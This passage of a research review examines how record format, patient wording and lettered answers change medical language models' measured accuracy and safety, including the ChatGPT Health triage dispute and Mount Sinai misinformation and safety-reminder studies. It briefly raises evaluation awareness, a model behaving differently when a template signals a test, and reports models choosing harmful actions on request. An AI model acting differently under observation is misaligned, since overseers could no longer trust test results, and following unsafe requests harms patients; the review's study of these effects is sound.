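| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 94.3 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 82.6 | 63.2 |
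| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 32.1 | 25.5 | 15.9 | 29.9 | 20.9 |

Changing the fields to fixed sentences made little difference for the stronger models. Most of their loss came with the note-style text, so prose by itself did not cause it. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, did very badly on the fields and better on both kinds of prose. On retrieval, GPT-5 fell only from 100% to 98.75%.

The paper reports a total of 1,624 questions, but its four categories (240 retrieval, 600 arithmetic, 383 comparison and 201 counting) sum to 1,424. GPT-5's counting scores fit 201 questions exactly, with 158 right answers on the fields and 125 on the note-style text. Its comparison scores do not fit 383 questions, since 72.22% of 383 is 276.6. The researchers may have averaged subgroups or used a different set of questions. Surprisingly, GPT-5 also did worse on comparisons than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini in every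 format. Its counting result is therefore the more reliable evidence of a format effect.

### Lost cues, length and conversion errors

Nguyen and colleagues name abbreviations and missing units as the main causes of error. A number is easier to assign to the right vital sign when "heart rate" comes before it and "beats per minute" after it. They tested this on the counting questions by abbreviating the names and removing the units in the fixed sentences. Reordering the readings or changing the punctuation had much less effect.

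The explanation fits small models better than large ones. Abbreviating the names and removing the units lowered Gemma-3-4B's score by 13 points, as much as the full note-style text did. The same two changes lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 3 points, while the note-style text lowered it by more than 10. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode lost 2 points from the two changes and 19 from the note-style text. Something else in the note-style text must have caused most of the drop in the stronger models. This part of the study did not include GPT-5.

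One possible explanation for the drop is length. The note-style records averaged 1,480 tokens, compared with 745 for the fields and 551 for the fixed sentences. Length alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of 10 points or more, since much longer nonsense padding barely changed GPT-5.5's average in the experiment by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang. But that experiment used different models and put the padding before the question, while here the extra words came between the numbers. A simple test would be to add neutral words to the fixed sentences until they are as long as the notes.

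Conversion errors could also explain part of the drop. The researchers checked 100 random outputs by hand and found 96% correct. If each output was a single set of readings, a patient with ten sets would have about a one in three chance of at least one faulty set. Many faults would not change the answer. For example, a wrong temperature does not affect a count of fast heart rates. Even so, conversion errors are more likely to affect questions that depend on the whole record than questions about one reading.

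The note-style text was also tidier than many hospital notes, because its wording came partly from exam questions and published case reports, which had been edited for readers. The loss could be larger on hurried ward notes.

### Prose compared with tables

*EHRStruct* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2025) compared four ways of turning a table of patient data into text: plain text, values separated by special characters, a graph of linked items, and ordinary sentences. The benchmark has 11 tasks, each with 100 questions from synthetic patient records (Synthea) and 100 from a database of real intensive care patients. The format scores match the paper's separate results for Synthea, so the comparison apparently used only the synthetic records.

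Yang and colleagues conclude that sentences help with counting and arithmetic, especially in strong models such as the Gemini and GPT series, but their detailed scores are much more mixed. When Gemini 2.5, the strongest model they tested, received sentences instead of plain text, its score rose from 92 to 98 out of 100 on counting but fell from 100 to 76 on subtraction and from 100 to 77 on addition. GPT-4.1 scored 2 to 4 points lower with sentences on all three tasks. With 100 questions, differences that small could easily be chance.

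The clear gains were in models that did badly on subtraction with plain text. Qwen-72B rose from 41 to 74 and Gemini 2.0 from 54 to 84. A sentence that names the patient, the quantity and the value may save a weaker model from matching a number to its column heading. The reason Gemini 2.5 got worse at sums it had done perfectly is less clear. The conversion may have changed the wording or rounding of some values, which someone could check by reading the 24 wrong answers.

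A developer who tested Gemini 2.5 only on counting would choose to present records as sentences, but would avoid that format after testing only subtraction. A clinical system may need to count and subtract for the same patient.

### When the conversion adds or selects facts

Several studies have found that models do better on structured summaries than on free text. These studies are less useful for isolating the effect of format, because converting the records usually changed the information too, as it did in the study of patients with narrowed heart valves.

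In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models the written findings from 4,293 brain scans at three Chinese hospitals and asked for the diagnoses. Some inputs were the radiologists' original text. For others, a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, had sorted the findings into fields such as location, shape and brightness. The researchers tested each version with and without brief clinical details, such as a history of head injury.

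The best model, DeepSeek-R1, named exactly the right set of diagnoses for 72.0% of patients from free text alone, and for 87.1% from structured findings and clinical details together. The 15-point gain cannot be credited to structure alone, because clinical details are extra evidence in any format. For example, a history of cancer makes it more likely that a mass in the brain is a tumour that has spread there, and a radiologist would use that fact too. Wang and colleagues conclude that both structure and clinical details helped.

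Part of the diagnosis may also have happened during structuring. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 write summaries that matched each possible diagnosis, so findings that pointed to the same disease may have reached the second model already grouped. Specialists checked 500 structured reports and found every field correct in 491. This is good evidence that the conversion preserved the facts, but the grouping could still have hinted at the diagnosis. Whether the benefit came from the format or the grouping, a hospital could get it by running the same conversion in live use. It would then need to test the whole process, including on patients whose findings the first model had sorted wrongly.

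*PHENO-RAG* (Celsa, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in liver cancer. The study used 489 clinical reports from a hospital in Palermo and compared eight open models' recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Accuracy rose when the models received structured notes, when the prompt included worked examples, and when software added relevant passages from treatment guidelines. With all three, the best model matched the doctors' choice of treatment in 86.5% of cases. The structured notes contained items that specialists use to choose treatment, such as tumour size, liver function and whether the cancer had invaded blood vessels. The models no longer had to find these items or ignore the rest of the report, which could matter more than the layout.

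### When no difference is weak evidence

In *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues (2025) gave four open models records of patients' first visits to four Nigerian hospitals and asked whether each illness was viral. The records were in JSON with numeric codes, such as "2" for female in the sex field, and the prompt included a key. The researchers suspected that the codes were hurting the models' performance, so they rewrote the records as plain sentences, but performance did not change.

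This result is weak evidence about whether format matters, because the models did no better than guessing when they had only the patient's record. Changing the format cannot make a model that is guessing less accurate, and it will not make it more accurate if the model cannot use the information. The records did contain useful information, since two conventional machine learning methods reached 79% and 81% accuracy on them. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that the JSON format did not cause these models' poor performance.

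The same caution applies to the medical prediction tasks in EHRStruct. When Gemini 2.5 predicted which patients would die, it scored between 56.8 and 58.7 in all four formats, on a scale where 50 is chance. Yang and colleagues found that no format consistently helped with tasks of this kind. Models that could do these tasks might still be sensitive to format.

A paired safety test should therefore include a task on which the system does well in at least one format. Otherwise, a low discordance rate may only mean that the system fails on the same patients in both formats.

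### Training on one format and using another

Those comparisons all used ready-made language models. In *Adaptable Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction from Heterogeneous Data using Large Language Models*, Lübeck, Wildberger and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on one format and tested it on another. They further trained a version of Mistral-7B on structured descriptions of 467,063 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model estimated each person's risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years.

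The researchers measured the model's accuracy with the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who developed the disease than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.738 on structured descriptions of standard risk factors such as age, smoking and blood pressure. On free-text notes, without having trained on any, it scored 0.685. Training it on ten notes raised this to 0.697. A model that had not first learned from structured data needed more than 1,000 notes to do as well.

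So most of what the model had learned carried over, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of format. Another language model wrote the notes from the structured data and sometimes replaced an exact figure with a phrase such as "the patient is obese", so lost detail could explain part of the drop. Real notes may also differ from the machine-written ones in more important ways. *From Structured Data to Clinical Notes* also reports strong accuracy on notes after training on structured UK Biobank data, but it appears to describe the same or closely related work, so it adds little independent support.

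A risk model can also become unsafe without any change in its AUROC, which depends only on how it ranks people. If every predicted risk were half as high on notes as on structured data, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but far fewer people would reach the threshold at which doctors offer treatment. A paired test of a risk model should therefore count how many people reach that threshold in only one of the two formats.

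Further training can also make a model more sensitive to format. Nguyen and colleagues found that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.7% on arithmetic with structured fields, compared with 60.8% for the original model. On note-style text, UltraMedical's score fell to 42.7%, while the original's rose to 66.3%. A developer who tested only on structured fields would have concluded that the medical training had helped.

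### Why the direction varies

Larger models handled regular layouts better. The choice between JSON, a table and a narrative greatly affected Mistral-7B's results but barely affected Llama-3.3-70B's. Size helped less with irregular text, and Llama-3.3-70B lost 14 points on comparisons when the readings were in note style. A capable model can find every value in a regular layout by applying one rule, but in note-style text it has to interpret each set of readings separately.

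The number of values a task requires probably matters for the same reason. GPT-5 got 1.25% of single readings wrong in the note-style text. If a counting question depended on ten readings and the errors were independent, the model would misread at least one of them about 12% of the time. Its actual loss on counting was 16 points. The calculation is rough, since some misreadings would not change the count. Still, a format could look harmless in a test of simple lookups and cause many errors in a summary of a long hospital stay.

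The effect of a conversion also depends on which cues it adds or removes. Headings that separate current drugs from past ones help, as do units beside numbers. Both prose notes and structured formats such as JSON can include or omit headings, units and readable names. This may be why studies that compare "structured" with "unstructured" input disagree so much, and why a hospital should describe its export in more detail than those labels provide before relying on any of the studies.

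Most of these results come from small or old models. GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model in any of the experiments, and the company has since released several successors. Current models would probably make few mistakes on Pator's lists, since a 70B model from 2024 was already almost perfect on three of the four layouts. Their performance on irregular notes, where GPT-5 still made many errors, is harder to predict. Repeating the note-style test on current models, with records of equal length and a full check of the conversions, would be more informative than another comparison of JSON with tidy sentences.

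## Test questions compared with patients' own messages

Software can put a structured record into several layouts without changing the facts. A patient's message is harder to match with a test question, because patients choose their own words, leave things out and usually expect an answer in prose, while many test questions make the model pick one answer from a list. In 2026 two research groups disagreed about how much these differences matter for safety in OpenAI's ChatGPT Health.

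### The ChatGPT Health triage test

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how urgently ChatGPT Health told people to seek care. They began two days after OpenAI first released it on 7 January 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which produced 960 responses in total. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, and some added an obstacle to getting care or a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms.

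Every prompt followed one template. It told the model to use only the information in the message, then gave the patient's details under headings such as "About me" and "My situation". Symptoms and history were in a bulleted list, and laboratory results came with reference ranges. The model had to reply with an explanation of up to 150 words, one of four letters and a confidence score:

- A: monitor the problem at home
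- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

If the model would normally ask questions first, it had to choose a letter anyway.

Three physicians set the correct answers, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters. In the vignettes with only one correct letter, ChatGPT Health chose correctly for 35% of the patients who could safely stay at home and 48% of the emergencies. It under-triaged the other 52% of emergencies, choosing C each time.

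That 52% is 33 errors in 64 responses, all from two scenarios. One was an asthma attack that four uses of an inhaler had only partly relieved. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health's explanations often mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences, even when the blood tests and oxygen level suggested that the lungs were starting to fail.

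During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Combining them with the original two emergencies lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because both depend heavily on which diseases the researchers picked.

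### What the reviewers questioned

In the peer-review file published by the journal, two of the three reviewers doubted that the prompts resembled real messages. One of them suggested letting the model answer freely and having physicians grade the replies. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variants rarely changed the outcome, so the 960 responses amounted to a much smaller test than it seemed.

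Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had tested only one template. They had chosen fixed letters for the answers to make the scoring reproducible, and they accepted that this could hide the hedged advice a model might give in prose. But they argued that vignettes give the model complete and organised information, so its errors with real patients would probably be at least as common. They also acknowledged that only a test on natural messages could show whether errors would be more or less common.

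OpenAI said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British news site for health professionals. The company has also said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). People will still ask it about emergencies, so the disclaimer does little to address the safety concern.

### The reply from Macquarie University

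Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the 52% depends on how the test asked for and scored the answers. The title of the paper's first version attributed the failure to the format, "not model capability". They have since softened the title and added a second experiment, whose main result was the opposite of the first's. Both experiments used other models because ChatGPT Health is not available in Australia.

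In the first experiment, five models answered questions about 17 new cases, which language models had written under a physician's direction. The models were right 63.6% of the time in the exam-style format and 70.1% with patient-style messages and free-text answers. Two AI graders converted the free-text answers into multiple-choice letters. The two conditions also used different background instructions, and some of the patient-style messages left out measurements.

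The most striking result came from one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in every run when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The effect of forcing a letter evidently depends on the details of the case as well as on the model. The results above seem to be strong evidence that the letters caused the failures, but the original prompts produced different results. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care for all 16 variants of the original symptom-only asthma vignette, even though it had to pick a letter. Claude Opus 4.6, which had chosen emergency care in all 25 forced-letter runs just described, chose it for only 7 of the 16. When the researchers removed the exam-style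 instructions from the original prompt, GPT-5.2's advice became less urgent.

### The original vignettes in four formats

The second experiment is more informative because it used the 60 original vignettes and tried to keep the facts fixed. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient's message. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Six models then answered in four formats. The last column covers only the basic versions of the four vignettes behind the original 52%.

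| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The two formats with letter answers give the best comparison, because no grader had to interpret the reply. Accuracy was slightly higher with the patient-style messages. Of 720 paired answers, 32 were right only with the patient's wording and 13 only with the original, a discordance rate of about 6%. The models under-triaged 10 of 48 emergencies with the patient's wording and 8 of 48 with the original. Natural wording alone seems to have done little harm, as long as the message kept all the facts. The comparison is imperfect because the models were asked to explain their answers in the original format but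 told not to in the patient-style one.

Free-text answers changed the results much more for the emergencies. Every under-triaged emergency received a C, but the advice was usually more urgent than a C indicates. For the DKA patient without test results, models typically said to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The scale has no letter for "today" and no way to record a conditional plan, which 60% of all free-text answers contained.

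Whether such an answer is safe depends on what the patient does next. A patient who has a ketone meter and follows every step will reach hospital in time, but one who only takes in "get seen today" might wait until the evening. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, a physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. That is mildly reassuring, but it was one physician's opinion of a small sample that the researchers had weighted towards hard cases.

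Disagreement between the AI graders added uncertainty. For the same free-text answers to the original wording, one grader's labels give an under-triage rate of 46% for emergencies and the other's give 25%. Most of the difference comes from the symptom-only DKA vignette, where the first grader counted one in six answers as sending the patient to the emergency department and the second counted five in six.

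### What remains of the original finding

The exam-style template cannot fully explain ChatGPT Health's failures. On the asthma vignette with test results, the six other models given the same template and the same letters chose the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16. The underlying model is a more likely cause. Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded that ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5-mini, which is older than any of the models in the second experiment.

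Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their results should be compared with 25%, not 52%, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic version. But the 25% figure makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was, because it got the symptom-only asthma vignette wrong in 15 of 16 variants, and the basic version was the exception.

The two groups also disagree about how urgent the asthma attack was. Ramaswamy and colleagues' physicians considered it an emergency, citing asthma guidelines. The physician who checked the reply's results thought seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours was defensible for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. If that is right, 28 of the 33 errors no longer count as errors, and the remaining 5 are among the 32 answers about DKA. A panel of emergency physicians who had not seen any model's answers could probably resolve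 this more cheaply than another round of model testing.

### How answer choices change a score

Forcing a choice can also make a model look better than it is. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 949 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. It got 82.1% right with the answer options and 59.9% without them. With four or five options per question, random guessing on the questions it missed without options would add only 8 to 10 points. The options must also have led the model to diagnoses it would not have produced without them, and patients don't supply a list of options.

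Lettered answers therefore hid correct advice in the asthma case and supplied missing knowledge in the exam questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe related research on smaller open models that may help explain the asthma result. Internal activity associated with medical concepts appeared while those models read the case, whatever the answer format, but not when they chose a letter. An exam-like template might also change a model's behaviour by revealing that the question is a test, a possibility known as evaluation awareness.

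Other instructions also affect scores. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a passage telling models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention. With this passage, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% on the patient-style messages, its best result in any format, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from about 81% to 66.7%. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that a safety result may not hold if a developer changes the instructions sent with the patient's message.

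### A trial with people asking the questions

A patient-style message written by a researcher still contains everything the researcher thinks is important. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the public write the messages. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each acted out one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three groups were each given one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Everyone then listed the conditions they had considered and chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

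| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose an action about as well and was better at naming a condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it did so roughly 47% of the time.

People usually quote the drop from 95% to 34%, but the choice of action matters more for safety. Accuracy on that choice fell much less, by about 12 points, partly because the models had not been very good at it to begin with. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

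Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those. The models made mistakes as well. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

Two tests without human participants failed to predict these problems. The models' scores on 236 exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In the second test, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

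The trial took place in 2024. Current models are much better at medical questions and may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also describing symptoms they had read about. Someone who is ill might mention more because they can feel the symptoms, or less because they are frightened or confused.

### Where the 61 points went

Raman and colleagues used data from this trial to illustrate their method of relaxing a benchmark's assumptions one at a time. The models' score fell from 95% to 83% when participants' own messages replaced the doctors' scenarios and the model replied only once. It then fell to 64% when the conversation had several turns, and to 34% when the participants gave the final answer. By this method, the participants' messages account for 12 points of the drop, the back-and-forth for 19 and the participants' decisions for 30.

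The sizes of the last two steps are uncertain. Bean and colleagues found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Using the 69% average instead of 64% would assign 14 points to the back-and-forth and 35 to the users' decisions. The order of the steps also affects the first two figures.

The 12-point loss on patients' messages reflects both natural wording and missing facts. Missing facts probably account for most of it, because in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' experiment, patient-style wording did not lower accuracy when the facts stayed the same and the models answered with a letter. This is only a rough inference, since the tasks and models were different. If it is right, a developer would gain more by teaching the model to ask good questions than by training it on informal English.

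More conversation made the results worse, even though it let patients add details. One explanation is that people steered the models. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so got narrow answers. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details.

A better input format cannot recover the last 30 points. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the correct ones. The scoring also favoured longer lists, because one correct condition was enough for an answer to count, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

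### Typos, spacing and tone

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' questions in nine ways that should not have affected the medical advice. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, changed the capitalisation, swapped or removed the patient's gender, and made the language more hesitant or more dramatic. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic or receive other medical resources.

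Dramatic language raised the rate of changed advice about self-care by 12.9 percentage points, typos by 7.0 and extra spaces by 6.4. Dangerous errors, in which the model wrongly advised less care, rose by 5.9 points with dramatic language but only 1.8 with typos, so most of the changes typos caused were not of this kind. The effect of typos is also easier to isolate, because simple text-editing rules added them, whereas a small language model rewrote the messages in dramatic language and may have altered some facts.

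After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. A developer that checked only overall accuracy would miss this difference.

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. They added typos, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, or deleted words, at several levels of severity. In 151 of the 270 combinations of model, task and change, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. In 15, it fell to less than half its original level. Deleting words reduced performance the most, which makes sense because it removes information.

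This is weak evidence about safety. One of the three tasks was identifying the emotion in a tweet, and one of the three models was BlueBERT, an older type of model that cannot hold a conversation. The results are also averages, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. One improvement came from losing important information, which would be undesirable in a medical system. A model had classified a summary about gallbladder cancer as a tumour, but the dataset's label was "digestive system disease". The model gave the expected answer after the researchers garbled the words "carcinoma" and "cancer".

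In a study by Li and colleagues, rewriting the MedQA questions in the first person changed GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy only from 59.9% to 59.6%, because nearly as many answers switched from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In total, 15% of its answers switched, though some of those switches were probably random.

Irrelevant facts can have larger effects than irregular spelling. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that in one scenario the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results added, although normal blood tests don't indicate whether someone is at risk of suicide. In another scenario, it appeared in 7 of the 16 variants without results and in all 16 with them. They found no consistent relation between the banner and either the test results or the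 severity of the case, so a developer could not have used one scenario to predict when the banner would appear in the other.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that a remark by friends or family playing down the symptoms affected some models more than others. For the symptom-only DKA vignette, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight variants without the remark but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16.

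### Tidying real patients' questions

Most of these experiments made a tidy case messier, but Li and colleagues started with 2,697 real questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. A language model rewrote each as a short clinical description in the third person, removing emotional language and irrelevant details. Five models then suggested diagnoses for both versions.

The researchers measured what share of each model's suggested diagnoses were plausible, and what share of the safety-critical diagnoses the model mentioned. Safety-critical diagnoses include conditions that a doctor would want to rule out because they are dangerous or urgent. The table shows results for two of the five models.

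| | GPT-5-mini, original | GPT-5-mini, tidied | GPT-4.1-mini, original | GPT-4.1-mini, tidied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that were plausible | 78.1% | 87.9% | 84.4% | 86.6% |
| Safety-critical diagnoses mentioned | 44.3% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 26.6% |
| Diagnoses suggested per patient | 7.48 | 3.42 | 4.53 | 3.76 |

All five models mentioned fewer safety-critical diagnoses when given the tidied messages. Testing on tidied messages would therefore make these models look more accurate, but also more likely to miss a dangerous condition, than they are with patients' own words.

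The cause may be the question at the end rather than the style of the message. The rewriting instructions required every tidied version to end by asking for the single most likely diagnosis, while the patients had often asked several things. A model asked for one diagnosis will give a shorter list, which will leave out more of the dangerous conditions. Researchers could separate the two explanations by ending both versions with the same question.

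The safety-critical lists are also imperfect. Three language models compiled them, and two clinicians who checked 50 cases agreed that a diagnosis was missing in 10. Giving patients longer lists of possible diagnoses is not always safer, because a patient who reads eight possibilities may worry about the wrong one or ignore them all. The physicians who originally answered these patients mentioned only 16.7% of the safety-critical diagnoses.

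### Whether tidy cases set a lower limit on error

In arguing that real error rates are unlikely to be lower, Ramaswamy and colleagues assume that real messages are like vignettes with some information missing. Bean and colleagues' trial supports this for messages that omit important symptoms. Under-triage of emergencies rose from 17% with the original prompt to 50% with patient-style messages and free-text answers, but missing information cannot explain that increase because the facts were the same in both.

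Test questions could also make a system look more dangerous than it is in real use. A model that must choose a lettered answer cannot ask the patient a question and wait for the reply, or tell them to check their ketones. Patients can also mention details that a vignette writer would cut, such as a fear of a particular disease, which might prompt the model to consider that disease.

Within the same test, errors can lean towards too much care for some patients but not for others. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' free-text results, vignettes with test results had 76 judgments of over-triage (too much care) and 34 of under-triage (too little). Vignettes with only symptoms had 94 judgments of over-triage and 103 of under-triage. People at home rarely have recent blood tests, so a test set in which half the patients have them will probably understate the share of errors that leave someone with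 too little care.

A developer should therefore not apply a standard correction to a vignette score, such as subtracting ten points to estimate live performance. It would learn more by comparing the two kinds of wording in the same answer format, then comparing answer formats with the same wording, and reporting emergencies separately. That would need many more emergency scenarios than the two at the centre of this dispute. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also propose letting the model ask questions and giving it prewritten replies. This would test whether the model asks for the right information, but only a study with real users can show whether people would provide it and act on the advice.

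## How document type and signs of testing change a model's safety behaviour

A language model may treat the same sentence about a drug as reliable in a discharge summary but doubtful in a forum post. Models learn from huge amounts of text, in which hospital documents are presumably right about medicine more often than forum posts are. Layout and vocabulary can therefore help a model estimate who wrote a text and how reliable it is. They can also help it estimate whether the input is a safety test, because few patients write lettered options under headings.

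Trusting some documents more than others is sensible. Suppose 1% of the advice in discharge notes is wrong, compared with 30% on a forum, and a piece of advice has an odd feature that is ten times as common in wrong advice as in right advice. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is wrong is about 81% on the forum and 9% in the note. A careful reader would challenge it on the forum and might accept it in the note. But hospital documents do contain errors, such as the outdated furosemide entry, and a reader who trusts these documents more would check them less closely. A developer who tested a model only on forum posts could see it reliably reject bad advice and wrongly expect it to do the same with hospital notes.

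### False advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

Mahmud Omar and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 how often language models accept false medical advice from three kinds of source. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the sources as real discharge summaries with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. The basic prompt was an instruction to check the text for anything medically incorrect. Ten other prompts presented the same text with a faulty argument, such as an appeal to a senior clinician's authority.

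The models accepted the false claim in 31.7% of 158,000 basic prompts, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for social media. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the rate for the physicians' vignettes only as low. If it was close to the social media rate, discharge notes must have made up about 60% of the basic prompts. The 31.7% depends on the mix of prompts, so it is not an estimate for any particular service.

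Accounts of the study's size differ. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai gives nine models and more than a million prompts. Both prompt counts could be right, because eleven wordings of 158,000 prompts make about 1.7 million, and counting the two questions the researchers asked about each, one on false information and one on faulty logic, would double that. This does not explain the difference in the number of models, which Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives as 20.

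GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims and the small model Gemma-3-4B accepted 63.6%. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best current models probably accept fewer false claims. But the basic prompt told the models to look for errors. A hospital system that summarises notes usually has no such instruction, so it might pass on more false claims.

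### Different documents contained different claims

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The 37-point gap between discharge notes and Reddit posts is weak evidence for this, because the claims were different too. For the discharge notes, two physicians made up advice, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, or dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it. The Reddit set contained 140 examples of popular misinformation, including claims about rectal garlic and foods that supposedly match prescription blood thinners. The models had probably learned from some of the many web pages that debunk popular myths, but nobody had debunked the physicians' inventions, and some of those were only slightly wrong.

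Science-Based Medicine describes the experiment as using one set of false claims written in several styles, a design that would have avoided this problem. But Mount Sinai's account and *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* both describe separate sets of claims.

The ten extra prompts are better evidence about wording, because they left the claim unchanged. Adding a senior doctor's endorsement raised acceptance from 32% to 35%, according to Science-Based Medicine, while an appeal to popularity lowered it to 11.9%. Wording can therefore matter a great deal, but the endorsement's effect was small compared with the gap between document types. A sentence of endorsement may be a weaker cue than the layout of a hospital note, so the layout could still explain some of the gap. The effect of popularity is harder to interpret, because "everyone says this works" is a common feature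 of misinformation and might also suggest a trick question.

A better experiment would put each false claim into all three kinds of text. For the patient with high potassium, her discharge note, a vignette and a post from another patient could each include the claim that she should switch to a potassium-based salt substitute, which would be dangerous for her. The researchers would also need true claims in each kind of text, since a model that called everything incorrect would otherwise look perfectly safe. In the original study, one model had a very low acceptance rate because it declined to answer in the required form.

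### Reminders to check before acting

Developers can add a safeguard to the instructions that accompany a case, and its effect may also depend on the case. A second Mount Sinai study, published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, tested short safety reminders on 20 open models. Each case asked the model, playing a hospital employee, to go along with something unsafe, and offered two harmful and two safe actions. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that the reminders reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% overall and helped 19 of the 20 models.

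The 601 cases included 501 vignettes and 100 cases based on discharge recommendations in MIMIC-IV. The supplement to the study's preprint, Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, gives the number of responses for each kind of case. These counts add up to the published totals and show a large difference between the two kinds.

| Harmful choices | No reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | 10.6% | 7.2% |
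| Cases based on records | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The record-based cases were a sixth of the total but accounted for 47% of the harmful choices made without a reminder. A developer who tested the reminders only on vignettes would have expected about 7% harmful choices, but the rate on the other cases was nearly 25%.

Input format cannot explain this difference, because the investigators had rewritten the records into the same short form as the vignettes. Each record-based case had a recommendation from the chart, a request to ignore it, and four lettered options. But the unsafe requests differed. The vignettes contained requests such as starting a procedure without consent or sending someone's psychiatric history to the media. The record-based cases contained requests to skip a follow-up blood test or leave out a laxative, which look more like ordinary scheduling decisions.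 Some readers might not consider leaving out the laxative harmful.

The study also varied how much pressure the request put on the model. In record-based cases without a reminder, models chose a harmful action 48.6% of the time with neutral wording and 48.0% with a direct order from a senior doctor. In vignettes, the order raised the rate from 9.6% to 11.5%. As in the misinformation study, stated authority had a much smaller effect than the choice of cases.

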